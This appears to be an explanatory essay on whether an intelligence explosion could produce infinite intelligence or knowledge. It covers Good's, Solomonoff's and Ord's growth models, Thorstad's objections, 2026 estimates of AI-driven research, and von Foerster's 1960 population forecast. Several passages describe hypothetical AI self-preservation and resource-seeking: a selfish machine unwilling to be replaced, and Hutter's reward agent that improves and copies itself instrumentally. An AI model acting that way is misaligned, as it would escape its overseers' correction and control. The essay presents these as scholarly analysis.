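# Would an intelligence explosion produce infinite intelligence and knowledge, and what would follow for its goals?

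## What the claim says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, far beyond the human level, that would be caused by AI systems building better AI systems. In this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI helps produce more capable AI, which then helps more. The loop already runs on a small scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

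Some accounts of the intelligence explosion go far beyond what the original argument supports. In these accounts, repeated self-improvement gives machines infinite capability, and a mind with infinite capability knows everything. In some, a mind that knows everything would also be harmless or good.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good remarked in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form in a few sentences, and *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher Chalmers, filled in the intermediate steps. The full argument runs as follows.

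1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine can therefore design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.
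6. If every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good wrote that the first such machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

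Step 6 includes the condition that every machine does what it can. Good (1962) had already observed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers counts such disinclination, along with disasters and active prevention, among the "defeaters" that could stop capable systems from using their capacities. Step 5 assumes that a better designer can always find a better design, which is true only as long as better designs exist.

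Good's argument does not involve infinity. His phrases "far surpass" and "far behind" compare machines with humans. He did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and without both quantities nobody can work out how high the series of machines would climb. Suppose that on some scale the cleverest human scores 1, the first ultraintelligent machine scores 500, the next about 667, the next 750, and the *n*th machine 1,000 × *n*/(*n* + 1). Good's conclusion holds in this case, because every machine improves on its designer and all of them leave humans far behind, yet none ever reaches 1,000.

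### How infinity came in

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added acceleration to Good's loop. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) saw no reason why machines more intelligent than people should not create still more intelligent ones in less and less time. He called the event "the Singularity". In mathematics the word can mean a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, but Vinge explained it in terms of prediction, as the point at which people must discard their old models of the world. He also described the process as an exponential runaway, and an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. His essay ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension. A mind far enough ahead of humans would meet that description without being infinite.

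The claim of infinite progress is older than Vinge's essay. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued for infinitely many improvements in four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, briefly restated that argument in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the essay's central passage. In this argument, once AI systems as capable as humans do the research on faster computers, each doubling of their speed halves the wait for the next doubling. The waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

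One correspondent told Yudkowsky at the time that nobody can extend a curve upwards and simply assume that it keeps going, since it might level off. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, answered by pointing to the essay's definition of smartness: what a mind sees as obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. That definition describes a kind of ability, but it would take a separate argument to show that the ability grows without limit. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky's page is now labelled "obsolete", and in later work Yudkowsky endorses neither its forecast date (2021) nor its argument from hardware trends.

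Yudkowsky's series is about speed. Chalmers uses the term *speed explosion* for a rapid rise in how fast machines compute, whether or not they also reason better. He treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, so either could happen without the other. Vinge had made much the same distinction when he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. Hutter, an AI theorist, points out that if an agent and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, only the pace of their interactions changes. But he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speed from intelligence, because some algorithms make better decisions when they have more computing power.

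Chalmers combines the speed and intelligence explosions by imagining that within two subjective years (two years' worth of thinking, which takes less clock time as the machines get faster), each machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this continued indefinitely, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. But he writes that, under the accepted laws of physics, we cannot expect the process to continue forever. He concludes only that speed and intelligence might both go far beyond human capacity in a short time. He uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything diverges to infinity. Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time.

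### Infinite, unbounded and vastly superhuman

Much of the confusion comes from running three descriptions together, and simple sequences of numbers are enough to keep them apart.

The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... is *unbounded*, which means that it eventually passes any finite number, however large. Every term is still finite. An *infinite* quantity would be larger than every term, so the sequence never reaches one. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... also increases forever, but no term reaches 1. Something that never stops improving could therefore follow either pattern, eventually passing every finite level or always staying below a fixed limit.

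Calling an AI *vastly superhuman* compares it with people and doesn't imply whether intelligence has a limit. Chalmers, for example, defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a system might be near the maximum possible intelligence or, if there is no maximum, still low on the scale.

If one term of the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... arrives each year, the sequence has no upper limit, but its value on any date is finite. If the gaps between terms shrink fast enough, the sequence passes every finite level before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Even then, its value at each moment before that date is finite.

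A report that some measure of AI is heading for infinity means little until one knows what it measures, and the choice of scale also matters. Replacing every score *s* below 1 with 1/(1 − *s*) turns 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... into 2, 3, 4, ..., so the scores no longer have a ceiling, although the machines haven't changed. Hutter applies this formula to an imaginary series of chess programs that approach perfect play, and on the new scale their intelligence goes to infinity. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program a thousandth of a point closer to perfection is only a tiny bit better at chess. Ord gives a more practical example, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. That figure becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, which only means that its reliability on those tasks has reached 100%.

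### Three links that can fail separately

With the terms in place, the full claim comes apart into three links.

- *Growth*: improvement reaches infinity, or at least has no ceiling.
- *Knowledge*: capability of that kind amounts to total knowledge.
- *Goals*: total knowledge or unlimited power changes what the system wants or does.

The growth link fails if physics or the nature of intelligence sets a limit. Even if it holds, the knowledge link can fail, as Ord's example shows, because a system that never errs on one range of tasks may know nothing about the rest of the world. Ord also argues that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge, and might face prediction problems it could not solve. The knowledge link could also hold without the growth link, since a machine might learn everything about a small, simple world and then have nothing left to improve.

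The part of the claim about goals depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* because it serves another goal. Hutter discusses an idealised agent whose only aim is to collect reward. He says it would likely improve itself, since this helps to increase reward, and would likely copy itself if it believed that copies would be useful for its own goals. Reward is this agent's final goal, while self-improvement and copying are instrumental goals.

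New knowledge often changes instrumental goals. A driver who learns that a bridge is closed no longer wants to take it but still wants to get home. Omniscience would make a machine good only if knowledge also changed its final goal, or if good conduct already served that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises this difficulty with his example of a machine that wants only to count grains of sand. Power, by contrast, can change what an agent does without changing what it wants, since an agent that no longer needs anyone's help has one less reason to cooperate.

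Good did not rely on intelligence to supply the right aims. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He would not have needed to say this, or to add his later proviso about docility, if he had thought that enough intelligence guarantees good behaviour. Vinge thought the new era too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, but he also counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. Hutter expects goals to shift through competition, not wisdom. Where many artificial agents compete for limited computing resources, he expects those that want resources to spread and the others to perish.

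### Why the question still matters

Hardly anyone who builds these models seems to take their infinities literally. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, studies equations in which a measure of AI capability rises to infinity within a finite time, and he says he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes this will actually happen. Modellers typically expect actual growth to depart from the curve before then, as a population that grows exponentially at first levels off when it runs short of room. The curve may still describe a large part of the growth. Ord quotes a remark in which even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

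Refuting the infinite version of the claim therefore refutes little. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, includes an objection from the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who rejects the prospect of "infinite (or at least extremely large) intelligence" because computers face limits of size and speed. The reply is that these limits exist but are far above the intelligence required to transform the solar system. Hawkins's objection goes wrong by treating infinite and extremely large intelligence alike. The existence of limits is a good reason to reject infinite intelligence, but it counts against extremely large intelligence only if the limits are low, which he would need to argue separately.

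Some forecasters who would reject infinite growth still assume its infinite end point. Ord notes that people discussing recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that it stops only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. Hutter openly does something similar. He proposes studying a society at the edge of an intelligence singularity as a population of agents that approximate AIXI, a most intelligent agent with a finite score, because mathematicians can prove things about AIXI. The proposal is precise, but how much it reveals about real machines depends on how close they would come to that ideal. Ord lists several things that might stop them well short of it: the hardware, the learning algorithms, the supply of training data, or some flaw in the AI that started the process. A forecaster who assumes an all-knowing system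 will predict that it never needs experiments or misjudges opponents, but a system that stalled for lack of data might do both. Such a system could also differ greatly from one that stalled for lack of hardware.

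## Solomonoff's argument for infinitely many improvements in four years

In Solomonoff's argument, AI systems run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, as in one version of Moore's law. The second then takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The waits add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years. After each doubling, the time left until the end of year 4 equals the wait that has just ended, so the total keeps getting closer to 4 but never passes it.

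Ord tells the argument this way, and it is the easiest version to check, but Solomonoff's original contains no such series. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described the loop with two equations. One tracks the size *c* of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, on a scale where the human community counts as 1. The other tracks *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Spending adds artificial scientists at the rate *Rx*, where *R* stands for the budget. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to *c*, and Solomonoff set that rate so that human scientists alone would halve the price every four years. Cheaper computing therefore buys more scientists, who make computing cheaper still. Combining the two equations gives

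dc/dt = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R.

Because *c* is squared, it reaches infinity within a finite time for any budget *R* above zero. At the starting price, a budget of 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year. Solomonoff gave the time to infinity as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. His own forecast used *R* = 0.1. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost 100 million dollars after forty more years of falling prices, and he assumed spending of 10 million dollars a year from then on.

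Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities like this one in science usually show that the equations stop being valid nearby. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He called infinity "a bit high" but still expected growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and lasers all arriving in a single year.

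### The growth equation

Most later work on the loop starts from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here *A* measures AI capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant *k* scales that speed, and the exponent *r* determines how strongly it depends on current capability. When *A* doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by 2^r.

For *r* = 1, dividing both sides by *A* gives dA/A = k dt. Integrating gives ln A = kt + ln A₀, where A₀ is the starting value, so A = A₀e^(kt). A therefore grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time.

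For *r* = 2, dividing by A² gives dA/A² = k dt, which integrates to 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and so

A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), and *A* passes every finite level before then. With A₀ = 1 and k = 1/4 per year, the solution is A = 4/(4 − t), which equals 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3 and 8 at year 3.5. These are the dates in Solomonoff's series, so the series and the equation with *r* = 2 describe the same growth, the series in jumps and the equation as a smooth curve.

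For any value of *r*, each doubling under this equation takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, that factor is below 1 and the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so there is a finite-time singularity. A small change in *r* near 1 can determine whether the model has a singularity. With *r* = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and if the first takes two years, the whole infinite series takes about 30 years. With *r* = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and capability keeps rising without ever reaching infinity.

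### Where the exponent comes from

Economists derive *r* from the productivity of research. The usual starting point is a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is above zero, because people find the easier ideas first and later ones take more effort. If *L* stays constant, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is less than 1, and progress is not even exponential. In Jones's account, growth in the number of researchers makes up the shortfall.

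AI changes what *L* can be. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. Ord shows what happens when one puts L = CA into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With *C* fixed, this is the growth equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. A singularity now follows whenever λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of new ideas. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and there is a singularity. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8 and growth slows down.

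Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio can be estimated from growth rates. In Jones's model the growth rate of *A* is δL^λA^(−β). This stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. So during steady progress, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, counting computing power as well as people in research effort. They take both efficiency and effort to have tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1.

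Ord cautions that, since *A* stands for efficiency, the explosion in such a model consists of ever more AI labour on the same hardware, and no individual system need be more intelligent than the first. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent. But a true intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

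In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than every exponential also has a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on using a power of *A*. Under the more general rule dA/dt = f(A), where *f* can be any function that stays positive, he shows that growth can be faster than every exponential without having a singularity.

His test works out how long the whole climb would take. If *A* is growing at 10 units a year, one more unit takes a tenth of a year, and in general a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

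t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

*A* passes every finite level before the date t* if this integral is finite, and no such date exists if it is infinite. For f(A) = kA^r, the integral is finite when *r* is above 1 and infinite when *r* is 1 or less, as before.

The counterexample is f(A) = A log A. It eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of *A*, so the growth it produces outruns every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so *A* stays finite at every moment. The solution is the double exponential A = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, *A* reaches about 523 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = A(log A)², *A* again reaches infinity in a finite time.

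Ord suggests that an *A* log *A* rule might arise if AI researchers learn from one another's work, so that each of *A* researchers contributes in proportion to log *A*. He admits that only a narrow range of rules lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and that a real process could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate work or ideas get harder to find. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

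### Ord's theorem

In smooth equations, each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design and train a model, or build a chip, before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the *generation time*.

If the generation time never changes, there can be no singularity, however large the gains, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, suppose each generation adds the square of the present level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five generations. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time, the length of one generation, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

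Ord's theorem covers loops whose rounds vary in length. Write T₁, T₂, T₃, ... for the generation times and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃, ... for the gains. Capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period;
- the gains have an infinite sum, so that capability eventually passes every finite level.

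If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so their total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, even infinitely many rounds leave capability below a fixed limit. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, all the rounds happen before a certain date and together raise capability past every level.

Both conditions must hold, and exceeding one does not make up for failing the other. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... years, the third and fourth together come to more than half a year, as do the next four and the eight after that, so the sum grows without limit. Ord imagines a loop with these generation times in which every round multiplies *A* by 2^A, and it still has no singularity. He compares it with a loop whose *n*th round takes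 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to *A*. These generation times shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum, about 101 years, and by then the small gains have carried *A* past every finite level.

Solomonoff's series passes both tests, since its generation times add up to 4 years and its gains in speed, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, have an infinite sum. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double with each generation to reach infinity in a finite time. It would be enough for speed to rise with the square of the generation number, though not merely in proportion to that number.

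The argument is therefore valid, but it assumes that the rounds can become arbitrarily short, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. A system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research, and gains from it alone would soon run out. Recursive self-improvement might shorten all of these rounds considerably, but each probably has a minimum length.

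### Solomonoff's series with a one-month minimum

Suppose no doubling can take less than one month. This limit doesn't affect the first five doublings, but the sixth takes one month instead of three-quarters of a month.

| Doubling | Wait with no minimum (months) | Complete at month | Wait with a minimum (months) | Complete at month | Speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
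| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 47.625 | 1 | 48.5 | 128 |

At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, the computers in the limited version run 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, reaching about 262,000 times the starting speed at month 60 and about a billion times at month 72, but it never becomes infinite.

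The one-month minimum is arbitrary, but a different minimum would produce the same pattern. With a minimum of one day, speed at the end of year 4 would be 2,048 times its starting value and would then double daily. The example also assumes that each round achieves exactly one doubling. If the AI systems managed a fourfold gain in one monthly round, a sixteenfold gain in the next and so on, growth would be faster than any exponential. The doubling time would shrink towards zero even though each generation still took a month, but capability would remain finite on every date.

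### Thorstad's objections

A minimum generation time rules out infinitely many improvements in four years, but it still allows enormous growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes even the weaker claim that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such unusual growth, sustained for so long, needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. He does not claim that such growth is physically impossible.

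Thorstad's first worry about growth is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Semiconductor research, the industry in Solomonoff's argument, became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in vastly more labour and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves.

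The growth models already include this difficulty, as Thorstad acknowledges of many of them. It is the β in Jones's equation, and it prevents acceleration only if it is greater than λ. Semiconductor research got much harder, yet progress continued because the supply of researchers grew quickly enough, and in the loop each advance would itself add to that supply. Thorstad replies that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. But the models compound it too, and growth still accelerates for some values of λ and β. So the objection shows that acceleration is not automatic, but whether it would happen depends on the sizes of the two exponents, which have to be measured.

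Thorstad's second worry is about bottlenecks. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and one slow step can hold up the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues find the same effect in their equations. If AI improves only one of two processes that a system needs, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its efficiency. They also discuss evidence that much recent progress in algorithms helps mainly in very large systems. If so, better algorithms might achieve little until companies build more computers.

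Bottlenecks can also ease. AI might start to speed up the slow process as well, and a firm that earns more from better AI can buy more chips and data, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published a note by two of these researchers on the possible bottlenecks. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a reply to anyone who thinks bottlenecks make an explosion impossible, but it does not supply the positive reasons to expect one that Thorstad asks for, so a person could consistently accept both the note's position and Thorstad's.

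The third worry is that intelligence may not grow in proportion to computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which performance in every field rose only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and he asks what that could mean.

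Part of this result comes from the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in terms of the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A singularity would still show up on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity passes every finite level, so does its logarithm. Thorstad asks what it means to be 33 million times more intelligent. This question doesn't affect Solomonoff's series, which concerns only speed, but anyone who infers unlimited intelligence from unlimited speed has to answer it. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff guessed that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would do much more than *n* times the science, because its parts could share all their information, whereas human scientists have to communicate in words. He offered no measurements, and Jones's model assumes that adding human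 researchers brings less than proportional returns.

Two philosophers have tried to give the positive reasons that Thorstad asks for. Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent design. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right, and the second suggests that the loop depends more on skill at AI research than on general intelligence.

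Bostrom divided the problem into how much design effort goes into AI and how hard intelligence is to improve. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He expected the difficulty to stay low because, for example, engineers could quickly simplify a computer copy of a human brain once they had one, or train a system on a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such gains might come fast at first, but sees no reason why they should continue over many orders of magnitude, and Bostrom conceded that work on brain copies might soon bring diminishing returns. Thorstad's argument gives us less reason to expect a long explosion, but neither his argument nor Bostrom's shows how far AI would get before growth slowed.

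### From exponential to plateau

In Ord's account, human researchers at first drive progress along an ordinary exponential. Then AI does more and more of the work, so each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, the growth rate stops rising. If each round still improves capability by the same percentage, progress settles into a new exponential, much faster than the first. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, growth is linear. Eventually, limits on computing, software or data leave no room for improvement, and capability levels off.

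In the one-month example, growth accelerates until month 46.5 and is then a fast exponential. For the first 46 months, the series that reaches infinity and the series with a minimum give exactly the same speeds on the same dates, so even an observer with perfect instruments could not tell them apart. Ord warns against predicting the outcome from early data because both the integral and the theorem depend on the whole course of growth, right up to infinity, and a slow stretch may come before or after a fast one. World population, for instance, accelerated for a long time before it slowed.

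Rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming either. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord calculates that if this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is faster than any exponential but still finite on every date.

He thinks measurement can still provide some evidence. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by more than 1%, that counts for an explosion, and a smaller increase counts against it. But most measures of AI are rough, and when the increase is close to 1%, a tiny error reverses the prediction. He recommends watching how the size of this increase changes over time, and how far and how fast generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

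### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues look for something weaker than a singularity, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that progress in AI would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In the growth equation, the condition is that *r* is above 1. They stress that the acceleration could begin and later stop.

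In their model, it happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the ratio λ/β. The second is the fraction by which research effort rises when AI becomes one unit more capable, and the third is the number of units by which capability rises as algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They put the first number at 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

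No study measures that number directly, so the economists make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6, well short of 1, which suggests that the loop was not strong enough to accelerate by itself over this period.

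That figure could be too high or too low. The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and making engineers faster raises research output by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest value could be higher.

The first number matters just as much. The economists assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If research effort still triples each year, the tenfold estimate raises λ/β from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because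 these estimates are so uncertain, the calculation is better evidence of which quantities matter than of whether AI is above the threshold.

More direct evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. The economists think acceleration could plausibly come first in tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and parts of programming, and that progress elsewhere might lag far behind.

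Anthropic also judges whether its models have begun to speed up AI research dramatically. In July 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. This agrees with the economists' estimate, but the two are not fully independent, because the estimate relies on reports from Anthropic's own staff. Better numbers would have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and asked the companies to publish it.

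## The 1960 equation that predicted infinity for November 2026

Records of AI's improvement loop cover only a few years, but estimates of world population go back two thousand years. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a researcher in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to these estimates. The curve grew much as computing speed does in Solomonoff's series. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so anyone can now check the prediction.

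### From cooperation to a hyperbola

The argument starts from productivity, *a*, the paper's term for the birth rate minus the death rate. A population of *N* grows at the rate dN/dt = aN. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. In most species *a* falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and space. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, rises for a while and then levels off.

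Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be an exception because they communicate. Communication allows them to form coalitions, and a population with strong enough links between its members can deal with nature almost as a single player. More people could then mean better protection from hazards and better living conditions, so *a* would rise with *N*. The paper expresses this as

a = a₀N^(1/k),

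where a₀ and *k* are constants to be found from the data. Putting this into dN/dt = aN gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), which is the growth equation with an exponent above 1. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

Here *t* is the date, t₀ is the date at which *N* becomes infinite, and *K* combines the other constants. When *k* is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and the population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves.

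### The data and the date

The three researchers collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to be copied from another. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

With these values, the formula is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

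The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, a close fit given that it has only three constants and covers two thousand years. The decimal date falls in the middle of November 2026, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

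The margin of 5.5 years shows how far the date might move if growth keeps following a curve of this shape and only the constants are slightly wrong. It doesn't include the chance that growth stops following the curve.

The paper points out that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecasts would have converged because population followed the curve over those centuries, but that doesn't show that population would keep following it. The curve also fails in the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe. The authors were amused by this result and explained that their assumption about communication is meaningless that far back.

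### The formula and the actual population

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' mid-year estimates. The estimates up to 2000 come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024), which reproduces the UN series, and the 2025 estimate comes from TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Formula compared with estimate |
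|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 14% too high |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 16 times too high |

For thirty years after the paper appeared, the world had more people than the formula gives, but conventional forecasts did worse over the same period. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula consistently beat demographers' projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Someone who rejected the formula in 1960 because an infinite population is absurd would have been right about 2026 but might well have made worse forecasts for 1990.

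UN figures suggest a world population of about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives 8.25 billion for October 2025, up 69 million from a year earlier, and the estimate assumes the same pace of growth for another thirteen months. The US Census Bureau's estimate is slightly lower, at 8.2 billion for July 2026, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

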